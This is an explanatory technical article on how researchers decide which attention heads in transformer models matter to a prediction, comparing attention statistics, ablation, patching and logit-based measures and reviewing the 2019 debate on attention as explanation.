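# Selection rates and attention magnitudes as criteria for which attention heads matter to a prediction

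## Attention heads, attention weights and tests of causal role

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer language model that carry information from one word of a text to another. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and they contain from about a hundred heads to many thousands. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a survey by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), reports that research on the inner workings of these models concentrates on heads more than on any other part. Much of that research starts by asking which heads matter to a given prediction, and the usual first step is to look at where each head attends. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about how well this identifies the heads that matter.

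The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has become a standard test case. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, favours "Mary" as the next word. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on 100,000 sentences of this kind with varying names, places and objects, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model and task, perhaps because it used a stricter scoring rule. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Which of them matter for predicting "Mary"?

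### From prompt to prediction

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Mary" and "John" are one token each. Each token becomes a vector (a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small) that encodes which token it is and its position in the text. The vectors then pass through the twelve layers. Each layer has an attention part, in which twelve heads run in parallel, and a feedforward part, which processes each position separately.

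Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth, the vector at a position is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and most later work on heads has adopted their vocabulary.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position (here the word "to") by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

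Only attention heads move information between positions. Any information at "to" about the earlier word "Mary" must have arrived through a head, so at least one of the model's 144 heads must matter.

### What one head computes

A single head at the position of "to" multiplies the residual stream at that position by one matrix to get a query, and the residual stream at every position up to and including that one by another matrix to get keys. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension, gives a score for that key's position. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, one for each position, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

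A third matrix turns the residual stream at each position into a value vector. The head averages the value vectors, using the attention weights, multiplies the average by its output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "to". In the order that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use:

$$\text{head output at } q = \sum_{j \le q} A(q,j)\, v(j)\, W_O$$

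Here *q* is the attending position, *j* runs over the positions it can attend to, A(q,j) is the attention weight, v(j) is the value vector, and W_O is the output matrix.

The attention weight is only one factor in each term of that sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that head X gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8, and that what it writes would raise the logit of "Mary" by 0.1 if the weight were 1. Head Y gives "Mary" a weight of only 0.2, but what it writes would raise the logit by 5 at full weight. X then adds 0.08 to the logit and Y adds 1, so ranking the two heads by attention puts them in the wrong order. The effect at full weight can also be negative, in which case more attention to "Mary" makes "Mary" less likely.

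Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head into two parts with separate parameters. The query and key matrices (the query-key part) determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices (the value-output part) determine what it writes once it has read. Attention weights therefore describe only the query-key part. Nobody disputes this, since it follows from the architecture, but it is an open question how often, in trained models, strong attention to a relevant word goes together with a large effect on the answer.

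The head computes v(j) from the residual stream at position *j*, which by the later layers holds a lot besides the word at that position. Earlier heads may have written information about other words into it. So a head in layer 10 that attends to the position of "Mary" is not necessarily picking up the name.

In most newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement. The same formula still applies. Heads in a group have the same v(j), but each has its own queries, and therefore its own attention weights, as well as its own share of the output matrix.

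### Changing a head and observing the output

A head's causal role is its effect on the model's output. Researchers measure this effect by replacing the head's output and running the rest of the model as usual, and what they learn depends on the replacement they use.

**Zero ablation** tests how the model performs without a head by replacing that head's output with zeros. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as a gate on each head's term in the layer's sum, equal to 1 normally and 0 for the ablated head. All later layers then work from the altered residual stream, so the test captures the head's whole effect, including its effect through later heads.

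Zero is not a neutral value, though, because later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a sort of constant, as Wang and colleagues point out. They also found the results of zero ablation noisy. Zero ablation is also easy to implement incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after W_O had mixed the heads together, which removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. On GPT-2 small, the scores from this faulty version were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two sets of top five heads did not overlap.

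**Mean ablation** replaces a head's output with its average over some set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the replacement preserved the information that a name belongs at this point but not which name. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the model needs the part of the head's output that varies from prompt to prompt. A head that writes the same thing every time will look unimportant under this test, even if zeroing it would ruin the model's predictions.

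**Activation patching** replaces the head's output with its output from a run on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which the researcher picks two similar prompts, saves the model's internal activations on one, then runs the model on the other while overwriting the chosen head's output with the saved version. The choice of second prompt determines what the test can detect. If the second prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the right answer becomes "John", and patching picks out heads that track which of the two names is the recipient. If it uses the names Alice, Bob and Charlie instead, patching picks out a wider range of heads. In both cases, a head whose output is the same for the two prompts shows no effect, however much the model depends on it.

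Patching can run in either direction. Noising inserts a head's output from the altered prompt into a run on the original. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the head's normal output was *necessary*. Denoising inserts the head's output from the original prompt into a run on the altered one. If "Mary" comes back, that output was *sufficient* to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use these terms, stress that neither result implies the other. If the prediction depends on two heads that must both work, noising either one breaks it, but denoising just one doesn't restore it. If either head is enough on its own, denoising one restores the prediction, but noising one changes nothing because the other still produces the answer.

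Zero and mean ablation also test necessity, so they too can make a head that contributes to the prediction appear unnecessary. This happens in GPT-2 small on the prompt above, where spare heads take over when researchers remove the main ones. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for such work that reserves zero ablation for cases where no contrasting pair of prompts is available.

A late head can be "sufficient" even though it could not have done the task alone. Its output in the original run already reflects what every earlier layer computed from the original prompt, so restoring that output also restores much of what those layers computed.

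### How much damage would any head do?

Removing almost any part of a model may hurt its performance a little, so an ablation result needs a baseline. A matched random control ablates the same number of other heads, drawn at random from the same layers. Huang used this control on a simple copying task, in which GPT-2 small sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.051 nats for random heads from the same layers and 0.029 for random heads from anywhere in the model. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the effect of the chosen five.

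Control heads need to come from the same layers as the selected heads, because heads picked by any criterion tend to be concentrated in certain layers. Four of Huang's five were in the first two layers, where a disturbance can spread through the rest of the model. *Thought Anchors* (2025) selected heads mostly in the late layers and, as a control, ablated *k* other heads from the same layer for every *k* selected heads. Without this matching, a difference between selected and random heads might only reflect a difference between late and early layers.

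Testing whether a set of heads matters requires comparing it with more than one random set. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied models that read both images and text, and measured how far they could steer an answer by forcing a set of heads to attend to a chosen part of the image. Layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so a researcher who compared a candidate set with only one of them could have reached almost any conclusion. Some earlier work on visual heads did rely on a single random set.

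Even a good control does not show whether the heads matter to this task in particular or to everything the model does. Huang compared the damage on copying with the damage on arithmetic. The gap between the two was somewhat larger for the chosen heads than for random heads (p = 0.078), but this difference weakened in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

### Direct logit contribution and logit difference

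Some of a head's effect can be measured without any intervention. The final residual stream is a sum, and the unembedding matrix acts on each term separately, so the logit of "Mary" splits into one term per head plus terms for the feedforward parts and the original embedding. Ferrando and colleagues compute a head's term, called its direct logit contribution, by multiplying the head's output at the final position by the "Mary" column of the unembedding matrix. They also split this contribution by source token. Each token's share is its attention weight times the amount the head would write if that weight were 1 (the 0.1 and the 5 in the invented example). GPT-2 small rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding, so the raw products are slightly off in scale, but Wang and colleagues found that approximate corrections gave similar results.

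A single logit means little by itself, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. A head that adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" doesn't change their relative probability. Researchers therefore prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Wang and colleagues report an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and on a prompt with exactly that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John". The measure also registers changes that accuracy misses, because when a model gets nearly everything right, an ablation can remove much of its confidence without changing any answers.

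Direct contribution leaves out a head's effects through later layers. An early head may write nothing that favours "Mary" and still determine where later heads attend. Its direct contribution is then near zero, but an ablation that lets the later layers recompute will show that the prediction depends on it.

### Why researchers look at attention first

One forward pass over the prompt yields the attention weights of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small at every position. Ablating the heads one at a time, as Huang did, takes a pass for each head. This is manageable for a model of that size: Huang's main set of experiments on it, controls included, ran in 199 seconds on a single processor without a graphics card, and the larger rerun took about seven minutes. But the computing time grows with the size of the model and the number of prompts. It grows much faster if heads are also ablated in pairs to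 find those that compensate for one another's removal, since 144 heads make 10,296 pairs.

Speed cannot fully explain why people use attention weights, because direct logit contributions also come from a single pass. Gradient-based approximations to patching are nearly as fast. The version that Ferrando and colleagues describe scores every connection in the model with two forward passes and one backward pass, though such approximations can miss components that matter. Attention weights also show which words a head attends to. Anyone can look at a picture of the weights and form a guess about what the head does, such as "This head looks at 'Mary'", without designing a second prompt or choosing a wrong answer.

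Inferring from attention weights that a model uses a head remains a guess. According to Kadir and Sonntag, where a head attends is correlational evidence, and showing that the model uses the head requires an intervention. To decide which heads to intervene on, researchers need to summarize weights that change from prompt to prompt as one number per head, commonly a selection rate, a mean or a variance.

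## How selection rate, mean attention and variance rank heads

Each statistic uses a set of *N* prompts like the one about Mary and John. In each prompt, the researcher marks a target token, which the model presumably has to read to get the answer right ("Mary" in the original example). On prompt *p*, head *h* attends from the final position to the target with weight $a_{h,p}$. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so 50 prompts give 7,200 weights, which each statistic reduces to one number per head.

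Mean attention and variance are the ordinary average and spread of a single head's weights:

$$m_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} a_{h,p} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{var}_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\left(a_{h,p}-m_h\right)^2$$

Neither depends on what any other head does. The selection rate does, because it is the percentage of prompts on which head *h* gives the target more attention than any other head gives it:

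$$\text{selection rate}_h=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[a_{h,p}=\max_{h'}a_{h',p}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If there are no ties, exactly one head comes first on each prompt, so the heads' selection rates sum to 100%.

It is easy to confuse this with the top-token rate, which compares tokens within one head. If $A_{h,p}(j)$ is the weight that head *h* gives token *j* on prompt *p*, and *t* is the target, then

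$$\text{top-token rate}_h=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[A_{h,p}(t)=\max_{j}A_{h,p}(j)\right]$$

A head can score high on one of the two rates and low on the other. Suppose every head gives most of its attention to the first token of the prompt (an "attention sink"). Then every top-token rate is 0, but on each prompt some head still gives the target slightly more attention than the others do, and that head comes first. In the opposite case, all 144 heads could have a top-token rate of 100%, but their selection rates would still sum to 100%. The retrieval score, a common measure for models that search long texts, is a top-token measure.

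"Selection rate" has no settled meaning in research on attention heads. The closest published measure is probably "selection frequency", which *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses to find heads that locate objects in models that read both images and text. For each of 1,000 pairs of an image and a phrase, the paper excludes heads that give the image little attention, then selects the ten remaining heads whose attention forms the most compact patches. A head's selection frequency is how often it is among the ten. As with a selection rate, heads are compared within each sample, but the comparison is on compactness rather than attention to a marked target, and ten heads are selected instead of one. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses "selection-frequency" more broadly, for any ranking by how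 often each head is selected across samples. A figure such as "selected on 80% of prompts" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the selection criterion and how many heads could be selected at once.

### Three heads, three rankings

An invented example shows how far the statistics can disagree. Three heads attend to the target on five prompts:

| Head | Attention to the target, prompts 1 to 5 | Selection rate | Mean | Variance |
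|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .50, .52, .48, .51, .49 | 0% | .50 | .0002 |
| B | .55, .56, .54, .55, .05 | 80% | .45 | .040 |
| C | .10, .10, .10, .10, .90 | 20% | .26 | .102 |

Head A has the highest mean but never comes first, because B is slightly ahead of it on four prompts and C is far ahead on the fifth. B's selection rate doesn't show that its lead is tiny or that its attention drops sharply on the last prompt. Selection rates also depend heavily on how many heads are selected per prompt. If the top two were selected, A's rate would rise from 0% to 100%, since it always comes second, while B's and C's would stay at 80% and 20%.

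The table only partly determines the top-token rates. Any weight above .50 guarantees that the target is the head's top token, so B's rate is at least 80%. C's rate could be anything from 20% to 100%, depending on how many of the first four prompts have another token with a weight above .10.

Suppose that one full unit of attention to the target changes the right answer's logit by +0.2 through head A, by −1.0 through head B and by +3.0 through head C. Multiplying by each head's mean attention gives average contributions of +0.10, −0.45 and +0.78. B, which has the highest selection rate, makes the right answer less likely, while C helps most despite having the lowest mean. C's lead over A doesn't depend on its one good prompt, since on the other four it adds 0.30 to the logit, about three times what A adds.

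This arithmetic assumes that a unit of attention has the same effect on every prompt. If the effect *e* varies too, the average contribution is

$$\overline{a\,e}=\bar a\,\bar e+\mathrm{Cov}(a,e)$$

so a head that attends to the target mainly when reading it helps will contribute more than its two averages suggest. None of the attention statistics can register this, because they contain no information about *e*.

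Even the corrected sum covers only what the three heads read from the target. Head B might read something from another token that more than offsets the −0.45. Like any direct contribution, the sum also leaves out effects through later layers.

Park and colleagues have some reassuring evidence about how often the statistics conflict like this in trained models, from eleven models that read images and text. In their task, the model gets an image and a phrase describing an object, and must write the coordinates of a box around that object. The target region is the image tokens inside the correct box. Existing scores for heads differ in three respects: which tokens the attention comes from (the words of the prompt or the tokens of the answer), whether to sum the attention on the region or only check whether the most-attended token falls inside it, and whether to average over samples or count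 selections. In four of the models, they varied these choices one at a time, masked the 20 highest-scoring heads, and measured the drop in accuracy.

It made little difference whether the ranking summed attention or took the top token, or whether it averaged or counted. The source of the attention mattered a great deal. Removing heads picked by attention from the answer tokens did larger and more consistent damage than removing heads picked by attention from the prompt. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the attention ranking did find heads the model depends on: masking the 20 heads with the most attention from the answer to the correct region left accuracy at about 7%, against 86% after masking 20 random heads.

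The statistics probably agree because so few heads attended to the region at all. Fewer than 15% scored above 0.001 on the scale Park and colleagues used. When most heads give a region almost no attention, almost any statistic will rank the same few highest. In the invented example, by contrast, three heads all give the region substantial attention.

Park and colleagues also masked the heads that Kang and colleagues' method selects, and this did much less damage than masking the heads they had selected themselves. Kang and colleagues had shown that the attention of frequently selected heads tends to overlap with the described object (rank correlations above 0.7 in every model), and that three heads are enough to locate it. This is useful for locating objects from attention maps, but it does not show that the model relies on those heads to locate them.

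### What else moves the numbers

Suppose a fourth head, D, is a near-copy of B that gives the target .01 more attention on each of the first four prompts. B's selection rate drops from 80% to 0 and D's is 80%, although B's attention weights, mean, variance and effect on the logit are unchanged. A reader of the ranking would conclude that B has nothing to do with the task. This is a practical concern because trained models do contain heads with overlapping functions, like the spare heads in GPT-2 small. Since a head's selection rate depends on which other heads it is compared with, a rate among the 12 heads of one layer is also not comparable with a rate among all 144.

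The number of heads also sets the chance level. If every head in GPT-2 small were equally likely to come first, each would do so on 1 prompt in 144, or 0.7%. A selection rate of 10% is about 14 times that. With 50 prompts, though, there is a roughly even chance that at least one head comes first three times by luck, a rate of 6%.

Real heads are not equally likely to come first, so a better baseline uses the model's own attention. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) scored heads for attention to the token they would need to continue a repeated sequence, then computed the same score 500 times per model with randomly chosen target positions. This gave a noise floor for each model, but a low one. In two of the three models with about a billion active parameters, more than a quarter of the heads exceeded the 99th percentile of the random scores, yet when Xu ablated heads, he traced the copying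 ability to three to six heads in each model tested.

Selection rates are also subject to sampling error. A rate of 80% on 50 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. On five prompts, the number in the table above, a head that ranks first on four has the same rate but an interval of 38% to 96%. Both intervals assume that the prompts are independent draws from the population of interest, and 50 copies of one sentence template with different names hardly meet that assumption.

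When a researcher picks the top head out of hundreds, its score is also likely to be partly luck. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024) uses attention from as many as 1,600 candidate heads to improve estimates of whether a model's answer is correct. It takes the ten best heads on a validation set rather than the single best, because noise from the size of that set probably affects the choice of a single winner. In its tests, the average of about ten heads also did better than either the top head or all heads together. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) measures a model's attention to letters it has observed in a game. To guard against luck, the paper ranks heads by their attention to the letters on one part of the data, keeps the smallest set that accounts for at least 90% of that attention, and then measures attention only on the other part.

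The number of prompts needed to rank heads depends on how sharply the heads differ. Park and colleagues recovered nearly the same top 20 heads from 5 to 10 examples as from 200. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labels heads by their mean attention to a few standard positions, such as the previous token or the first one, and reports that 77% to 87% of heads keep the same label when different examples are drawn.

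Prompt length also matters, because attention weights have to sum to 1. Say a head's query-key score for the target is 3 higher than its score for every other token. The softmax then gives the target

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+(n-1)}$$

of the attention on a prompt of *n* tokens. That is .61 for the 14 tokens of the Mary-and-John prompt and .07 for a prompt of 256 tokens, though the head distinguishes the target from the rest equally well in both. Mean attention therefore falls as prompts get longer, and a mixture of short and long prompts produces a high variance by itself. The selection rate has an advantage here, since all the heads face the same prompt.

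Xu corrects for length by dividing the attention on the target by what each position would get under an even spread:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *k* the number of target positions. Xu requires a ratio of at least 30 to assign a head to a type and at least 50 to include it in the set for ablating the copying ability. On Xu's 256-token sequences, a ratio of 50 corresponds to an attention weight of about .20. On the Mary-and-John prompt the ratio can never exceed 13, so no head could pass either threshold. Nor does the correction make the hypothetical head's score constant. Its selectivity is 7.9 on the short prompt and 18.6 on the long one, so the raw weight falls with length and the ratio rises.

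### What low and high variance can mean

A high mean and a low variance, like A's steady .50, could reflect a head that performs its function reliably, which would be a reasonable basis for selecting it. They could equally reflect a head that attends to the second position in the prompt whatever word is there, if the target is always in that position. A researcher can distinguish the two by moving the target and checking whether the attention follows it.

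High variance is just as ambiguous. C's jump from .10 to .90 might be noise, or C might attend to the target only on prompts where the prediction requires it. Variance can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show which prompts produce the high weights.

A low variance can also result from a low mean. For weights between 0 and 1, the variance is at most $m_h(1-m_h)$, so a head with a mean of .01 has a variance below .01, however much its weights vary relative to that mean. Ranking heads by variance therefore partly ranks them by mean.

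*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) uses variance for a more suitable purpose, which is to find heads whose attention patterns could be replaced with fixed, precomputed ones. One of the candidate scores measures how far a head's pattern on each input departs from its average pattern. A low score means the average is a good substitute for the real pattern. The paper describes this score as a measure of reconstruction error "rather than functional importance", and adds that it also depends on how concentrated the attention is.

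A head with constant attention can still write different things on different prompts. For example, if A always gives the target half its attention, what it writes may change when the target changes from "Mary" to "Alice". So low attention variance is no reason to expect mean ablation to leave the prediction intact.

### Weighting attention by the size of what the head reads

All these statistics share the weakness of attention weights themselves, which is that they omit what the head writes. The best-known repair comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector that goes with it:

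$$\|\alpha f(x)\|,\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

The double bars stand for length, α is the attention weight, and *f(x)* is the head's output if all its attention were on the vector *x*.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested their method on BERT, Google's 2018 model, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads give a surprising amount of attention to commas, full stops and a special separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed that these weights were large, but found that the heads took very little from these tokens, because the vectors tended to be short where the attention was high. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero (−0.06) for ordinary tokens. A statistic based on raw attention would therefore badly overstate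 how much the heads took from the separator.

*Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) looks for heads that are dormant, or effectively switched off, on a given input. It sets their outputs to zero and concludes from four benchmarks that those outputs were unimportant. Because the dormant heads differ from input to input, a head's average over many prompts can combine prompts where it was active and prompts where it was dormant.

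Output size does seem to indicate which heads dominate. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) ran 100 factual prompts through GPT-2 medium and translated each head's output into a ranking of the words it favours. Only the few heads with the largest outputs in a layer favoured many of the same words as the layer's combined attention output. The other heads had little visible influence on the combined output.

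But a length is never negative, so value-weighting doesn't show whether a head pushes the model toward the right answer or away from it. If the vectors in the three-head example have lengths proportional to 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0, value-weighting gives A, B and C scores of .10, .45 and .78. This correctly moves C to the top, but it also puts B above A, although B pushes the model away from the right answer. Heads like B also occur in real models. When Katz and Belinkov ran the Mary-and-John prompt through GPT-2 small, they found a head in layer 10 whose output gives "Mary" the lowest rank in the vocabulary. If such a head has a large output, it gets a high score for a contribution in the wrong direction. A long vector may also point in a direction unrelated to the choice between "Mary" and "John".

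*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gets at direction with a separate score, which measures whether a head's value and output matrices turn a token's embedding into a higher logit for the target token:

$$W_U[\text{target}]^{\top}\,W_{OV}\,W_E[\text{source}]$$

W_E is the embedding matrix, W_OV is the product of the head's value and output matrices, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The score can be negative, so it would flag a head like B. However, it uses the bare embedding of the source token rather than the vector that the head reads. The direct logit contribution, split by source token, uses that vector, keeps the sign and takes about as little compute. Using only the length to rank heads by direct effect therefore seems hard to justify.

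Kobayashi and colleagues also ran into a difficulty when they used their measure to rank heads. In a German-to-English translation model, they used attention to match each English word with its German source and compared the matches with human ones. In the best layer, value-weighting lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0% when they matched source words to the English word the model had just taken in, and from 47.7% to 41.4% when they matched them to the word it was about to produce. But across heads, larger weighted vectors went with fewer errors for the word just taken in (a correlation of −0.44) and more errors for the word about to be produced (+0.56). The researchers didn't explain this contrast, but it means at least that a head with a large output can be a poor guide to the relation the analyst had in mind.

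Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, tested a simpler version against interventions. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector, then rescaled the results to sum to 1 within each head. The multiplication discounts attention to unimportant tokens, but the rescaling removes any overall difference in size between heads. A head whose value vectors are all tiny gets the same scores as one whose vectors are all huge, provided the proportions match. For each head in Llama-2-7b, they compared the average score with the head's effect when they patched its output into a different prompt. The correlation was 0.63 for heads that copy single tokens and 0.44 for heads that copy whole words or names, so the scores account for about 40% and 19% of the variation in measured effect. They would be decent for listing candidate heads but poor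 for deciding which one matters most.

### Two heads with nearly equal attention entropy

Some studies drop the target altogether and measure only how concentrated a head's attention is. The usual statistic is normalised entropy,

$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}A(j)\log A(j)$$

which is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when it spreads evenly over all *n*. Researchers often treat a low value as a sign that a head is doing something specific.

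*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) checked this against ablation in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. Each of its 18 layers has three heads that carry information between groups of columns. The researchers gave the model synthetic tables in which the answer was *a* × *b* + *c*. In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 had the same entropy, 0.22, but ablating head 0 had almost no effect, while ablating head 2 had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, roughly five times that of any other head they ablated on this task.

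The difference does not appear to be due to chance in the sample. Head 2's effect was 0.078 with 64 examples and 0.076 with 512. On a second task, with 50 input columns instead of three, the heads' entropies were again close (0.22 for head 0 and 0.24 for head 2), and head 2 again had a clear effect (0.066) while head 0 had almost none. Both tasks are artificial, though, and the model is not a language model.

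Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens get the attention, so two heads can have the same entropy while attending to entirely different columns. Gupta and colleagues report how concentrated the attention is but not where it goes. Head 0 may attend to columns that don't matter, or it may attend to the right ones but write nothing useful, or write something that another head also supplies.

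## Text classifiers: the dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first thoroughly tested whether attention indicates importance in 2019, on models that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Most of these classifiers were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and they had a single attention layer instead of many heads. The dispute was about which words mattered to a decision, but several of the arguments also apply to heads.

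A typical classifier turned each word into a vector and ran the vectors through a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions. This gave a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. The attention layer assigned the hidden states weights $\alpha_t$ that summed to 1, and the final layer used only their weighted average:

$$c=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

All the information used for the decision had to pass through *c*, unlike in a transformer, so there was unusually good reason to treat the weights as an explanation. Papers often displayed them as a heat map over the text. But the hidden state at each word also depends on the rest of the text, so the weight at the position of "waste" may partly reflect other words.

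### Correlations and shuffled weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance and whether moving the attention to different words changes the output. Both should hold if such heat maps explain predictions. They ran these tests on film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects, hospital discharge summaries and several sets of questions about short texts.

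For the first test, they compared the weights with the gradient, which estimates how much the output would respond to a small change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out, which deletes the word and records the change in output. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for the gradient, which means that, barring ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of just over two thirds of word pairs. For leave-one-out, it averaged about 0.30. On posts about hockey and baseball, τ was at most 0.14 for either measure.

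Long texts contain many words that don't matter, and the more or less random ranking of these words could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this. But the gradient agreed with leave-one-out better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average, and the same noise should have affected both comparisons. They also replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processed each word separately. Attention's agreement with the gradient then rose to about 0.65 on the IMDB reviews and the sports posts. Much of the low agreement therefore seems to come from the BiLSTM mixing words together before the attention layer.

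For the second test, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The search found weights concentrated on "was" that gave the same probability, and shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They found similar cases in every dataset. The clearest exception was the discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few words identify the condition almost by themselves and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

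Some of this apparent insensitivity may come from measuring changes in probability. A rise from 0.010 to 0.016 is only 0.006 in probability, but it increases the logit by about 0.48, which would be enough to move a prediction from 50% to 62%. Researchers who test attention heads now usually avoid this problem by measuring logit differences.

### Erasing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored the original words and tested only whether the attention weights correctly ranked the hidden states by their importance to the final layers. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed. Their texts were questions sorted by topic and reviews sorted by rating, with five or ten categories.

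In the models that attended to whole sentences, erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually had a larger effect than erasing a random one. When it had a smaller effect, the two sentences' weights tended to be close. But erasing the top sentence flipped the decision in only about 9% to 14% of texts, even though these models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. Several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic, so erasing one needn't change the decision.

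Serrano and Smith tested the whole attention ranking by erasing weights from largest to smallest until the decision flipped. They compared this with erasing weights in random order, in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and in order of that gradient times the weight. The attention order often flipped the decision with fewer erasures than the random order. But in every model with a context-mixing encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as those where attention needed fewer. The product of gradient and weight often needed slightly fewer still. This product corresponds to the attention weight times the effect per unit of attention, the calculation that corrected the ranking of heads A, B and C.

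Encoders again made a large difference. Decisions flipped much sooner when the encoder mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and even sooner when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

A little algebra shows how a large weight can have a small effect. Erasing weight $\alpha_i$ and rescaling the others moves the average by

$$c'-c=\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(c-h_i)$$

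If $h_i$ is close to *c*, erasing it changes little, even when $\alpha_i$ is large. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how similar the hidden states were in LSTMs, which work like BiLSTMs but read only forwards. They averaged the cosine between each hidden state and the mean hidden state, which gives 1 if all the states point the same way. This average ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets, and was 0.69 on IMDB, where random vectors would score 0.08. When they trained the network to keep its hidden states apart, the IMDB figure fell to 0.08 and accuracy dropped by only about one percentage point. Across their datasets, shuffling the attention weights of such networks did change the predictions, and attention ranked the hidden states more accurately. Whether attention weights are informative therefore depends partly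 on the vectors they weight.

### What follows if other weights give the same output

Suppose a review contains both "waste" and "awful", and the hidden state at either word would be enough for a firmly negative prediction. The model attends to "waste". Moving all the attention to "awful" leaves the output unchanged, so attention to "waste" was unnecessary. It still contributed to the original prediction, which came from the hidden state at "waste".

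Now suppose that all the hidden states are nearly identical. Moving the attention again changes nothing, but this time the weights don't matter, since any others would produce almost the same average. Swapping weights can't distinguish these two cases, but spreading the attention evenly over a long review can. Neutral words would dilute the evidence from "waste" and "awful" in the first case, but would make no difference if the states were all alike.

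The same ambiguity arises when ablating a head has no effect, since a spare head may have taken over.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, similarly objected to Jain and Wallace that attention might provide an explanation without providing the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights fit that output. No one had shown that a trained model would produce such weights.

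"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first trained the classifier with equal weights for every word to see whether the task needed attention. This differs from imposing equal weights on a finished model, because a model can learn during training to manage without useful attention. On two news datasets, F1 (a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, with 1 as perfect) dropped by less than 0.01, so the paper excluded those datasets as uninformative.

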